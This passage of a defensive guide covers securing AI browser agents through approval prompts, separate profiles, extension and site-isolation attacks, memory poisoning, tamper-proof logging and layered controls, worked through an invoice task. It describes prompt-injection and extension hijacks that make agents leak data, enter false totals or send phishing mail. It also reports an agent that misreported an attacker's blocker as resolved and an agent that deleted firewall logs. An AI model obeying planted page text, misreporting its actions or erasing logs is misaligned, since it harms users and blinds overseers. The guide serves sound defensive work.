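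Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In the study of damaged files, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. Some users in those reports had switched prompts off to avoid hundreds of them in a session.

But fewer prompts do not automatically make people more careful. In Yan's study, the group that saw 10 prompts approved slightly more of the excess actions than the group that saw 18. The session was probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the study can't show what would happen after a week of use. The result does suggest that people also approve unwanted actions for reasons other than fatigue, including that the actions look helpful. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although the task hadn't included a call.

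### Whether a few well-placed prompts still work

The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval prompts that people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". A company that counts each click as a human check may give the agent more power than it otherwise would. The click also makes it easy to blame the user when something goes wrong. Users may not notice the problem, since Yan's participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the least.

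The usual reply is that people ignore routine prompts but still think about rare and important ones. Anthropic's usage data offer some support, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, though, so the difference is weak evidence that they would notice an attack. None of these studies compared a few prompts for irreversible actions with a prompt at every step.

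Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that Anthropic's check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In its permissions guide, Anthropic tells users to watch closely, or consider returning to manual approval, when work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

A person should approve only the decisions that need their knowledge, and firm limits should handle the rest. Information-flow rules can also remove some prompts by showing that no untrusted text influenced an action. In the invoice task, the agent's account should not be able to change bank details, so the bookkeeper would never be asked to approve such a change. The agent could save each total as a draft without asking. The bookkeeper would then review one list that shows every supplier, invoice number and total beside the original invoice,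 and post the bills personally. For 30 invoices, the bookkeeper would do one careful review instead of answering 30 prompts, and could catch a false total before it led to a payment.

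## Where should the browser run, and what should survive a task?

An agent's browser should have access only to the accounts and files its task needs, and as little as possible should remain when the task ends. For most people, that means using a separate browser profile. A virtual machine or a hosted browser can keep a hijacked agent further from the user's files and network. But no location protects the accounts the agent uses, because the browser has to be signed in to them wherever it runs.

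### Four places to run the browser

A browser profile is a set of cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions that the browser keeps separate from those of other profiles. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on the user's real one and has its own operating system. The entries below are based on how each arrangement works, not on tests.

| Place | Sessions and tabs in reach | Files in reach | Internal network | Main cost |
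|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | Every site where the user has signed in, and any tab the product can read | Whatever the browser or the agent's file tools can open | Same as the user | No set-up, but the most to lose |
| Separate profile | Only sites signed in to in that profile | Same as the everyday profile | Same as the user | Signing in again |
| Virtual machine | Only those inside the machine | Files inside it and any folders it shares with the real computer | Often the same as the user, unless an administrator blocks it | A second operating system to run and update |
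| Hosted browser | Only those opened there or transferred to it | Files on the remote machine | None without a special connection | Another company holds the sessions |

Running an agent in a user's everyday browser profile is hard to justify if the agent reads pages that strangers can write on. The University of Washington quotes David Kohlbrenner, who co-led its tests of seven browsers, warning even fairly savvy users not to trust agents with a browser that contains their email or bank logins.

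A separate profile takes a few minutes to set up and removes most of those logins, but it doesn't limit network access. Many internal pages, such as a printer's settings, accept anyone on the office network, so an agent with no cookies can still open them.

A virtual machine can close that gap if an administrator blocks its route to internal addresses and turns off shared folders and the shared clipboard. The administrator can also save a clean copy of the machine and restore it after every task. The bookkeeper would still need one shared folder to keep the files downloaded during the invoice task.

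Hosted browsers are best for work that needs no login, such as comparing prices on unfamiliar sites. A hostile page that took over the remote browser would find none of the user's accounts or files there. Once the user signs in, the hosting company holds a live session, and anyone who broke into its servers might be able to use that session. Before accepting that risk, a customer should ask how long the company keeps cookies and screen recordings, and whether customers ever share a machine.

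For the invoice task, the separate profile suggested earlier would suit a small company well. A hosted browser could reach the same three sites, but its provider could also get into the accounts.

### Malicious extensions

An everyday browser also contains extensions, and some can take control of an agent. In September 2026 the security company Forever Security published BragJack, research showing that one extension could take over the AI assistants in five products. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), the extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

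Each assistant has a component inside the browser that can view the screen or act on pages, and that accepts commands from one trusted page on the vendor's website. Extensions can't normally send commands to that component, but they can change web pages. The researchers' extension changed the trusted page, and the component then accepted the extension's commands as the vendor's.

| Product | What the extension gained | Vendor's response |
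|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots and profile data, but not control of the agent | Fixed in January 2026; $7,000 bounty |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, profile data and browsing history | $7,000 bounty |
| Edge | Control of the agent | Fixed on 2 July 2026; $5,000 bounty |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | $900 bounty |
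| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | $600 bounty |

Only the Chrome and Edge flaws have entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, with severity scores of 8.8 and 4.2 out of 10. The other three findings are supported only by Forever Security's own account. All five were demonstrations, and the victim must already have installed the attacker's extension.

That condition is plausible. In January, Security Boulevard's *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts* (2026) described a campaign of 16 extensions that took over users' ChatGPT sessions. The operators could then reach whatever the users had connected to ChatGPT, including Google Drive and Slack. Fifteen of the 16 extensions were in Chrome's official store.

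Claude's extension has repeatedly had this kind of problem. ShadowPrompt, described earlier, let a hostile web page give Claude instructions. In May, IANS's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reported LayerX's finding that any other extension could also give Claude instructions, even one without special permissions. In July, Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) described a third flaw. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Manifold Security showed that another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

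Running the agent in a browser profile with no other extensions is a better defence against attacks from extensions than training the model to ignore hostile web pages. A company can also restrict which extensions its employees install. Training does little against these attacks because the attacker's instructions arrive through the channel meant for the user.

A clean profile may not be enough if the same AI account is signed in elsewhere. Anthropic's Dispatch feature let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, a program that can run commands on their computer. Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) that an extension able to control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run code on any computer signed in to the same account. If an employee used a personal account on a work laptop, an extension on their home computer could therefore run code on the laptop.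 Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, who works for Forever Security, argues that other Claude features have the same design. The work agent should have its own AI account.

### When a web page takes over its part of the browser

Modern browsers run each website in a separate process, called a renderer. This protection, known as site isolation, is designed for cases where an attacker finds a bug that lets a page take over its own renderer. The page still can't read other sites unless the attacker finds another bug to escape the renderer's sandbox.

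Lee, Keum and colleagues showed in *Site Isolation is Dead* (2026) that an agent can let an attacker reach other sites without escaping the renderer. The agent's main component runs outside the renderers and receives the user's instructions as internal messages. It also exchanges messages with the renderers to get page content. In the products they examined, this component didn't check which process had sent an instruction. A page that had taken over its renderer could therefore send an instruction that looked like the user's, and the agent would carry it out on other sites.

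The researchers tested two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions: Nanobrowser, Sider, Eko, Magical, WebPilot, HARPA AI and Bardeen. Forged instructions worked on all but WebPilot, which could do little more than summarise pages. A related attack on the agents' stored data worked on all nine, exposing the key to the user's AI service in seven and past conversations in five.

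In one demonstration, BrowserOS fetched an unpublished paper from a conference submission site where the user was signed in and passed its abstract to the attacker. In another, Nanobrowser used the victim's past conversations to write a convincing phishing email and sent it from the victim's Gmail account.

The attacker still needs a browser exploit, which is far harder to obtain than hostile text. Lee and colleagues used known bugs in an old version of Chromium. They count about one published Chrome flaw every two months that would let a page run its own code in a renderer, so a browser that is slow to update can be exposed for a while. Small projects that build a browser from Chromium must release each fix themselves. The study excluded closed products such as Comet, whose internal design is harder to examine.

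The browser already keeps its own record of which process sent each message, and a hijacked page can't alter it. The agent should use this record to accept instructions only from the panel where the user types, and should keep conversations and keys in storage that renderers can't read.

BrowserOS fixed the reported problems, but the other vendors had not replied when the researchers wrote. BrowserOS also changed its design so that a small server on the user's computer receives the instructions. The researchers found that a hostile web page could send forged requests to that server without a browser exploit, which made the weakness easier to use than before.

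Trail of Bits likewise says that poor isolation made its attacks on several agentic browsers possible. It compares these attacks to web attacks that developers spent decades learning to prevent. Unit 42 warns that building an assistant into the browser may let attackers send commands to the browser's core.

### Why an open debugging connection gives full control

Developers usually connect an agent to Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a website-debugging interface that common automation tools such as Puppeteer and Playwright also use. The protocol has no password or other authentication, according to *When your user is an AI agent*, a blog post by a developer who works on Chrome's tools for agents. When Chrome starts with a debugging port open, any program on the computer can request the connection's address and use it. If a developer opens the port to the network, other machines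 can too.

Anyone who connects to the browser can read every cookie, including those that websites hide from scripts, open any tab, and run code in it. The site restrictions and approvals described earlier offer little protection when they are part of the harness, because another program can bypass it and connect to the browser directly.

Chrome 136 and later won't open a debugging port on the user's default profile, which makes it harder to connect an agent to that profile by accident. To open one, the developer has to specify a separate data directory, which gives that copy of Chrome its own cookies, saved passwords and encryption key. Chrome for Testing, a version meant for automation, doesn't have this restriction, so developers should give it a disposable directory.

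Since version 144, Chrome has let agents use the everyday profile with the user's consent. The user turns on debugging in a settings page, then approves each connection, and Chrome shows a banner while the connection lasts. The approval ends when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts. Users have asked for approvals to last longer, but the Chrome team replied that it knew of no simple way to do this without letting any program on the computer reach the same data. The approval doesn't limit what an agent can do once it is connected.

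Some tools give each task a "browser context", which works like a private window with its own cookies. Contexts are useful for testing a site as two users at once, but they aren't a security boundary, because anyone connected to the browser can switch between them. Tasks that must not see each other's accounts need separate data directories and separate copies of Chrome.

The post compares connecting a coding agent to a local browser with giving it command-line access, which is a fair comparison for a developer who already runs such tools. But a bookkeeper has no reason to accept the same risk and should leave debugging off in any browser signed in to company accounts.

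### What a task leaves behind

The sessions on all three sites may stay open after the invoice task, so the bookkeeper should sign out on each site.

Downloaded files also remain after a task ends, so a later task could upload last month's invoices to the wrong site or read a file in which a stranger has planted instructions. Giving each task its own download folder prevents most of this, provided the agent can't open the other folders.

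Access granted to third parties is easier to overlook because the website stores it, not the browser. Hossen's agents, for example, approved an outside program's access to the user's account. Deleting the browser profile, or even the whole virtual machine, would leave that program connected. The user has to remove it from the account's list of connected applications. An address registered to receive billing events also has to be removed on the website.

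### How memory carries an attack into later tasks

Many assistants remember earlier conversations. Kim and colleagues grade agents by whether their memory is absent, ends with the session, or persists across sessions. Persistent memory makes an agent more useful for repeated work, but it also allows memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information or hostile instructions in the agent's memory to affect later tasks.

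Kim and colleagues treat this mainly as an attack by someone who already has access to the agent's internals. A browser agent makes the attack easier because it may store what it reads on a page. The attack can then take effect weeks later, when the agent is on a legitimate site and a scanner checking the current page would find nothing.

In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, described earlier, Atlas, Gemini and Comet mixed facts from different sites when they answered from past conversations. The facts were harmless, so the tests show that memory can mix sources, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed in planting a false fact.

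In the invoice task, a stranger could send a message claiming that a supplier has changed banks. The agent might not act on it that day. But if the bookkeeper asks for the supplier's bank details in a new conversation a month later, the agent could answer from memory without mentioning where it read them. Splitting the job into separate tasks, as suggested earlier, would not prevent this if all the tasks shared one memory.

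An agent that handles money is safest with no persistent memory. The bookkeeper can keep standing facts, such as which portal belongs to which supplier, in a short instruction that the agent can't edit.

### Resets and expiry times

Published advice mostly ties expiry to an event, such as the end of a job, and gives few fixed times. The limits below for tokens, 1Password and debugging come from guidance or from how the products work. The others are reasonable defaults for the invoice task.

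| What remains | How to reset it | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in sessions | Sign out on each site, then delete the cookies | At the end of the task |
| Access tokens | Revoke them at the service that issued them | With the job; often after about an hour |
| Logins released by 1Password | None needed | When the task ends, the browser closes or nine hours pass |
| Debugging approval in Chrome | Disconnect the tool | On disconnection or restart |
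| Downloads | File the checked invoices and delete the rest | At the end of the task |
| Agent memory | Turn it off, or delete it in the AI account's settings | Before the next task |
| Third-party access | Remove it in each website's account settings | After any task that did not call for it |
| Sites the agent may always use or sign in to | Remove them in the product's settings | When the recurring job stops |

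For agents that work without supervision, *When your user is an AI agent* recommends a clean, disposable profile with no personal sessions or payment methods. The invoice task runs once a month, so with a new profile the bookkeeper only has to log in three times per run. An agent that checks a portal every hour would need to stay logged in, so the company should rely on a narrow account role and replace the profile on a fixed schedule. A reset removes what an attacker left in the browser, but it can't reverse a payment or a changed bank detail, so the company needs a separate recovery plan for those.

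## What should be logged, and who should read it?

A company should record every action its agent takes and store the record where the agent can't change it. Software should check each entry as it arrives, and people should read the alerts and a short list of results. The browser agents on sale in 2026 produce only part of this record, so a company also needs the logs of the websites its agent uses.

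### What logs are for

Logs can help stop a run in progress, reconstruct an incident afterwards, and show who did what. Stopping a run requires a warning before the harmful action takes effect. An investigator reconstructing an incident needs to know what the agent had read as well as what it did.

A website's own logs usually can't show whether the user or the agent acted, because both use the same session. HUMAN Security's *Perplexity Comet* explains that Comet gives websites no identity signal they can verify and looks like ordinary human traffic. HUMAN sells software that detects agents by their behaviour, but such an inference would be weak evidence in a payment dispute.

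A separate account for the agent solves this problem on sites that allow one. But the site's log wouldn't show whether the bookkeeper's request or a stranger's message led the agent to enter a particular total. The harness is better placed to record this, because everything the model reads and does passes through it. The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point for logging and monitoring.

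### A useful record of one action

The guidance described earlier lists topics to log but doesn't specify which fields a record of a browser action should contain. These fields would cover the invoice task.

| Field | What the harness should record |
|---|---|
| Task | The user's exact request, and a run number shared by all its entries |
| Time | When the model proposed the action and when the harness carried it out |
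| Origin | The page's scheme, host and port, taken from the browser |
| What the agent saw | A saved copy of the text or image given to the model, and where any value it typed had appeared |
| Action and target | The command, and the label and identifier of the button or field |
| Data sent | The exact text or file, and the site that received it |
| Rule applied | The rule that allowed or blocked the action |
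| Approval | Who approved it, when, and what the screen showed, or a note that no approval was necessary |
| Credential | The name of the login or token, never its value |

The saved pages can expose secrets even if the credential field doesn't. The harness should blank out password fields and remove cookies, tokens and password-reset links before saving anything. Full copies also reduce privacy, since they include whatever else was on the page.

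### Two entries from the invoice task

Suppose a supplier's portal shows an invoice for £1,240, and a stranger's message beside it tells the agent to enter a "corrected" total of £1,420. The invented log entries below show the same step in a normal run and in a run where the agent obeyed the message.

| Field | Normal run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Run 12: fetch the November invoices and enter the totals | Run 12: fetch the November invoices and enter the totals |
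| Time | 1 December 2026; proposed 09:14:07, carried out 09:14:08 | 1 December 2026; proposed 09:14:07, carried out 09:14:08 |
| Origin | Accounting application | Accounting application |
| What the agent saw | Bill form (page copy 41); the amount appears in the invoice's total line (page copy 38) | Bill form (page copy 41); **the amount appears only in the delivery message** (page copy 38) |
| Action and target | Type into "Total" on the draft bill for invoice 2207 | Type into "Total" on the draft bill for invoice 2207 |
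| Data sent | £1,240 to the accounting application | £1,420 to the accounting application |
| Rule applied | Agent may edit draft bills | Agent may edit draft bills |
| Approval | Not required for drafts | Not required for drafts |
| Credential | Login named "accounting-agent" | Login named "accounting-agent" |

The record of what the agent saw reveals the attack. The amounts also differ, but £1,420 is a plausible total, so a reviewer who saw only the hijacked entry would have no reason to question it. The two runs would look identical in a log of only clicks and web addresses.

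Before the harness saves a draft, ordinary code could make this comparison for every bill by checking whether the amount appears in the invoice's total line. This check would catch the false total in the message, which most of the controls described earlier would miss, but it would not catch a false total in the invoice itself.

Other attacks would show up in other fields. If the agent copied accounting figures into the portal's message field, the record of data sent would contain text from a different site. A changed bank account would appear in the fields for the action and its target.

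### Keeping the record trustworthy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to monitor an agent's inputs, outputs and internal steps, such as tool calls and reasoning. Some vendors keep the model's full reasoning private, so customers can't always collect it. The harness can still record each proposed action and the information the model received before proposing it.

The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. An agent's account of its actions is not evidence that they were right. In Hossen's delegated-approval experiment, an agent that was asked only for a summary approved a third party's access and then reported that the blocker was resolved. The "blocker" came from the attacker's note. The model's written reasoning calls for the same caution, since it may help an investigator find the hostile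 text but can repeat that text's false claims.

For the invoice task, the company should compare the harness's log with the accounting application's history. The log shows which total the harness tried to save, and the history shows which total the application stored. If the history includes a change that the harness never made, the bookkeeper may have made it by hand, or someone else may be using the session.

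The comparison is useful only if the agent can't edit the records. The agencies recommend isolating agents so they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

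The harness should therefore write the log itself and send each entry immediately to a separate system that the agent can't log in to. That system should accept new entries but reject changes to old ones. A log kept only in the browser profile would also disappear if the company followed the advice on resets and deleted the profile after a task.

### What current products record

Chrome's work log, shown in the browser tab, lets the employee see what the agent is doing and step in. Berschadski says this log contains the agent's "exact logic". If the model writes the log's explanations, they deserve the same caution as its final report. Chrome's history also labels pages that the agent opened in the background. In August, Google was testing a separate Gemini tab in the history for actions such as downloads and password fills, as Cubbins reported in *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history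 tab to audit your AI* (2026).

Administrators get a different record, which Google describes in *Chrome log events*. They can search it for events such as visits to unsafe sites, newly installed extensions and successful sign-ins. Chrome Enterprise Premium adds events for file transfers and for uploading, downloading, printing or pasting sensitive data. As of May 2026, none of the listed fields specifically marked an action as the browser agent's.

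Berschadski says Chrome's data-loss rules now inspect agents' activity too. But the event list doesn't mention text typed into a form, and an agent might leak figures by typing them into a message field. The list also includes attempted uploads, so an entry doesn't prove that a file reached the website. A company should test typed text and uploads with harmless data before relying on this log.

Perplexity has a separate event type for Comet's automated actions. According to Perplexity's *Audit Logs*, every entry includes the time, the user's email address, the IP address and the browser's user-agent string. An entry may also include a session identifier and event-specific details. Perplexity says the logs cover the user's input, the agent's steps and its answers, but it gives no sample entry for a Comet action. The buyer should check whether these entries include the page's origin, the target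 and the text the agent typed.

Perplexity sends log entries in real time to a server the customer chooses, which keeps a copy away from the agent. If the customer sends them to Slack instead, Perplexity shortens any detail over 500 characters, which could cut off the part an investigator needs. The feature requires an enterprise account with at least 50 seats or one user on the Enterprise Max plan, so many small companies won't have it.

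OpenAI offers compliance logs to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. Its *Compliance API documentation* describes them as append-only, meaning new entries can't overwrite old ones. Enkrypt AI, which sells monitoring based on these logs, says they cover prompts, responses and tool calls from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Codex can also work in Chrome, but OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* states that OpenAI keeps no separate complete record of the extension's actions and stores browser activity only when it enters the chat, for example as page text, a screenshot or a tool call. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation still said this in October, after an update let ChatGPT fill in forms and send messages in the user's open tabs. A trial run would show which of these actions reach the exported log.

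In *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, Rijo (2026) found it unclear which ChatGPT plans include tab control. If cheaper plans include it, their customers could have an agent acting in signed-in accounts but no access to the compliance logs.

Administrators should also record which tool controlled the browser. Digital Matters reports that OpenAI's site policies for browsers don't apply when ChatGPT uses Computer Use (which operates the computer through its screen) instead of the extension. A log entry that names only the website could therefore wrongly suggest that the company's site rules were in force.

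Companies that tried OpenAI's Atlas browser before its retirement may have few records to investigate. During the business beta, Atlas sent no data to the compliance logs or to security-monitoring tools, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*.

### How much to keep

The invoice task produces a manageable amount of data. If each of 30 invoices takes 20 actions, a run has 600 log entries. Saving a 500-kilobyte screenshot for every action would produce about 300 megabytes of screenshots. Saving each distinct page once and referring to it by number would reduce this considerably.

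Important entries are harder to find in larger deployments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be large, repetitive and loosely structured. They recommend logging that saves storage without losing critical information. A company could keep the short action records for longer than the page copies, but preserve the copies from any run that raised an alert.

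The vendor's retention period may be too short. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and advises customers to download them continuously if they need them for longer. If the bookkeeper's company pays its suppliers after 30 days, a misdirected payment may go unnoticed until the vendor's log has expired. The company should keep its own copy at least until it has reconciled the payments with its suppliers' statements.

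### Alerts and the delay before detection

The agencies suggest using fixed rules or a baseline of normal behaviour to trigger alerts or pause an agent. Fixed rules seem a better starting point for the invoice task, because a monthly job provides few examples of normal behaviour.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to open a site outside the task's list | Block the action and pause the run |
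| An amount doesn't match the invoice's total line | Pause before saving the draft |
| Text from the accounting application is about to enter a supplier's portal | Pause before typing it |
| The agent tries to change bank details or delete a log | Block the action and alert an administrator |
| Someone installs an extension in the agent's browser profile | Stop runs until an administrator has checked it |
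| The accounting application shows a change missing from the harness's log | End the session and investigate |

The harness can apply the first four rules before an action takes effect, while a warning from an exported log comes later. Perplexity sends log entries as events happen, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that its compliance logs had "minutes-level latency". An agent can submit a form in seconds, so a warning from either log could come after the damage.

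A company can accept a longer delay if it can undo the agent's action. A few minutes matter little if the agent can only save drafts and the bookkeeper posts the bills later. But if the agent has already sent confidential figures to a supplier, an alert can only help the company stop further leaks and work out what the supplier received.

An alert should also trigger a response without waiting for someone to open an email. The agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For the invoice task, the harness could stop accepting the agent's actions and end its sessions, while keeping the log and page copies for the investigator. Google's administrator tools can also act automatically when log events meet preset conditions, but only in some Workspace editions.

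### Who should read the logs

The bookkeeper should read the list of draft bills after each run, but alerts should also go to someone else, such as the owner or an IT administrator. The bookkeeper may have approved the action that triggered the alert, and an attacker who has taken over the bookkeeper's account could dismiss it.

Few people need the full page copies. A company could give its administrator the action records and allow access to the page copies only for an investigation. Similarly, only the owner of an OpenAI workspace can grant access to the messages in its compliance logs, though administrators can grant access to some narrower categories, such as sign-ins.

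Companies can also have an AI agent read the logs. Google has released an open-source connector that lets an agent review recent data-loss events in Chrome and carry out other management tasks. This could help with the volume of logs, but file names, web addresses and saved page text can all contain words an attacker wrote, so the agent reading them is exposed to prompt injection too. It should have read-only access and no power to dismiss alerts or change the rules.

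## How do the controls work together in a real deployment?

In a sound deployment, fixed limits restrict what a hijacked agent can do, and model-based checks make a hijack less likely. The same controls protect much less in the wrong combination. For example, a company can hide a password from its agent but still leave the agent with full control of the account.

### The invoice task with a hostile message

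Suppose the bookkeeper starts a single run that covers both supplier portals and the accounting application. On the first portal, an attacker has written a message beside invoice 2207 to make the agent enter £1,420 instead of £1,240, replace the supplier's bank details, copy the company's unpaid bills into the message field, and open the attacker's site. A fake login page on that site is meant to capture the accounting password.

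| Step | What the message could achieve | Control that could stop it | Deterministic? | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Put the attacker's words in front of the model | A program that passes on only the invoice fields | Yes | Page scanning, which misses some attacks |
| Planning | Add the attacker's aims to the agent's plan | Model training; a second model that vets actions | No | The limits on every later step |
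| Visiting a site | Open the attacker's site | An allowlist that the harness enforces | Yes | Network limits on the machine |
| Using a credential | Get the accounting password | A password manager that checks the page's address | Yes | A second factor on a separate device |
| Acting on bank details | Redirect future payments | An account role that can't edit suppliers | Yes | A second person's confirmation of the change |
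| Acting on the total | Make the company overpay | A comparison with the invoice's total line | Yes | The bookkeeper's review of the drafts |
| Sending data | Publish the unpaid bills on the portal | Separate runs for the portals and the accounting application | Yes | A pause when accounting text is about to enter a portal |
| Recording | Hide the attack behind a reassuring summary | A harness log on a separate system | Yes | The accounting application's own history |

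Suppose the first two controls fail and the model acts on the message. The harness blocks the attacker's site because it isn't on the allowlist, so the agent never reaches the fake login page. The accounting application's server rejects the change to the bank details because the agent's role doesn't permit it.

The agent can still publish the unpaid bills. It is allowed to read them in the accounting application and to type on the portal, so neither the allowlist nor the role prevents the leak. In a single run, only a check on the source of the text would catch it. If the company splits the job between agents, the agent that reads the message has no accounting session and can't collect the bills.

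When the agent types £1,420 into the draft, the harness pauses because the invoice's total line shows £1,240. An attacker can get a false amount entered without giving the agent any instruction, so this attack needs its own check. Kim and colleagues classify attacker-supplied values for financial fields as a separate kind of attack from prompt injection.

The comparison requires code that can find the total line without the model. A company that has such code could use it to extract the total directly, so the model would never need to read the message. If the invoices are scans that no simple program can read, the company can use neither control, and the bookkeeper has to catch the false total in review.

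### Controls that depend on one another

Credential isolation protects little unless the company also limits the session. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* describe Device Bound Session Credentials, a Chrome feature that lets a website tie a session to one device, making a stolen cookie much harder to use elsewhere. Google began gradually releasing it on Windows with Chrome 145 and on macOS with Chrome 147. But the feature doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the session, because the agent already runs on that device and doesn't need to move the cookie.

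A limited role restricts the agent only if the bookkeeper isn't also signed in to the accounting application in the agent's browser profile. Otherwise, the agent can act with the bookkeeper's full powers. Chrome Enterprise doesn't solve this problem because, as Berschadski describes, it applies an employee's access rules to the employee's agent. The agent can't do more than the employee, but it may be able to do just as much.

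An allowlist limits which sites the agent can open, but without control of outgoing data, the agent can still leak information through any permitted page where outsiders can read what it writes, such as one with a message field, public reviews or a shared document. The company therefore also has to decide what the agent may type on each site.

Approvers need trustworthy facts from the harness. Suppose the approval screen shows the amount the agent is about to enter beside the invoice total. If the harness takes that total from the agent's notes, the bookkeeper will see two matching figures of £1,420 and approve the entry, even if the invoice gives a different total. The harness should take the amount from the form field and the total from the invoice itself.

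### How much a second check adds

Suppose one check misses 5% of attacks and another misses 10%. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If one check misses 5% of attacks, a second misses 10%, and they fail independently, 0.5% of attacks get past both (0.05 × 0.10). If the same text defeats both checks, the second adds no protection and up to 5% of attacks can get through.

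| How often the second check fails when the first has failed | Attacks that get past both | Successes in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.5% | 5 |
| 40% (partial overlap) | 2% | 20 |
| 100% (the same text defeats both) | 5% | 50 |

People seem to tend to miss the same dangers as automatic checks, though the evidence comes from small counts. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code testers, described earlier, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall but only 6 of the 116 that the automatic check allowed. About 10.4% of the dangerous commands would therefore have got past both, compared with 11.0% that got past the automatic check alone. If people and the check had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

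Anthropic's coding tests are consistent with this. Based on the published rates, about 20% of successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 still worked after Anthropic added its probes, compared with about 81% for Claude Sonnet 5, which far fewer attacks could mislead. Attacks that can mislead a more resistant model may also be better at getting past probes, though the probes might just work less well with Sonnet 5.

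Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different information. A sentence that misleads one model can also mislead another that reads the same page, but a server that enforces an account role doesn't read the page.

Multiplying miss rates is less useful for deterministic controls. The limited role blocks every attempt to edit a supplier but no attempt to enter a false total, so it has no single miss rate. It's more useful to list the outcomes the company most wants to avoid and make sure at least one deterministic control covers each.

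### A set-up for a private person

Chrome's auto browse feature used to require one of Google's two most expensive AI subscriptions. McNeal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, that Google was extending it to AI Plus subscribers in the US and India. Most of these subscribers have no administrator to set an allowlist. The strongest limit they control is which accounts the agent's browser is signed in to, so choosing those accounts is the first step.

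1. Create a browser profile for the agent with no other extensions. Sign in only to the sites the task needs, and stay signed out of email, banking and the password manager's website.
2. Keep passwords and codes out of the chat. Let a password manager fill in the login, or pause the agent and type it by hand.
3. Give access to one site at a time. ChatGPT's Chrome extension offers to allow a site once, allow it permanently or allow all sites, according to Digital Matters, and "once" is the safest choice. In Claude in Chrome, use manual mode.
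4. Turn off the agent's memory. OpenAI applies the Memories setting in Codex to browser tasks too, so switching it off there also covers the browser.
5. Make payments and change account details personally.
6. Sign out afterwards and remove any lasting permissions. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* explains that the extension's settings list the approved sites and let the user revoke each one. Chrome keeps a separate list of sites where Gemini may sign in.

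Someone booking a hotel could let the agent compare rooms in this profile, then take over to enter the card details. A hostile review might still lead the agent to recommend a bad hotel. But the agent couldn't reach the person's email, and it would have no card to charge unless the booking site had one saved.

### A set-up for a company whose staff use a browser agent

The company should start by giving the agent its own user in the accounting application, with the limited role described earlier. Next, it should decide who may use an agent and on which sites. The main products have different names for these settings.

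| Product | Who may use it | Which sites it may use | Other routes to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | The Gemini app setting and `GeminiSettings`, both on for the pilot group; `GeminiActOnWebSettings` for auto browse | `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs` and `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs` | Extensions the pilot group doesn't need |
| Claude in Chrome | "Enable for your team", with Chrome's management tools limiting who can install the extension | Allowlist and blocklist | Personal accounts, through the `forceLoginOrgUUID` policy; tasks started from Claude Desktop |
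| ChatGPT Enterprise | Browser Use, through a policy for the pilot group | Site rules that users can't override | Computer Use; the in-app browser if nobody needs it |

For the invoice task, each list of permitted sites should contain the two portals, the accounting application and any separate site that stores invoice files. The blocklist should include payroll, banking and the password manager's website, in case somebody later adds more sites to the permitted lists.

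It is unclear which companies can use Chrome's auto browse. *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms* (Still and Berschadski, 2026) announced in April that administrators could turn it on by policy for eligible Workspace users in the US. But a Google help page for administrators lists it as currently unavailable for managed users. Administrators should check whether the feature works in their company's account before planning around it.

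Google also warns that changes to Chrome settings usually apply within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, so a policy change is too slow to stop an attack in progress. The company needs a faster method, such as suspending the agent's user account in the accounting application.

Claude in Chrome may be running before anyone has configured it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, the extension is on by default for Team plans, and for Enterprise plans unless an owner has already disabled it. In organisations that have enabled HIPAA, Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, the extension stays off until an owner turns it on. Anthropic's steps for a pilot begin with enabling the extension, then setting a restrictive allowlist and limiting who can install it. Limiting installation first is safer, because staff can otherwise install the extension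 as soon as it is enabled.

The same allowlist and blocklist cover the browser built into Claude Desktop, but that browser has its own switch under the Cowork settings, so turning off only the extension would leave employees with another browser agent. Enterprise customers that use custom roles can limit Claude in Chrome to certain roles. Anthropic doesn't support zero data retention for the extension, so a company that requires it for supplier data can't use Claude in Chrome for this job.

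Anthropic's 1Password integration is off by default. A company whose pilot users have Macs should turn it on, because employees may otherwise paste passwords into the chat.

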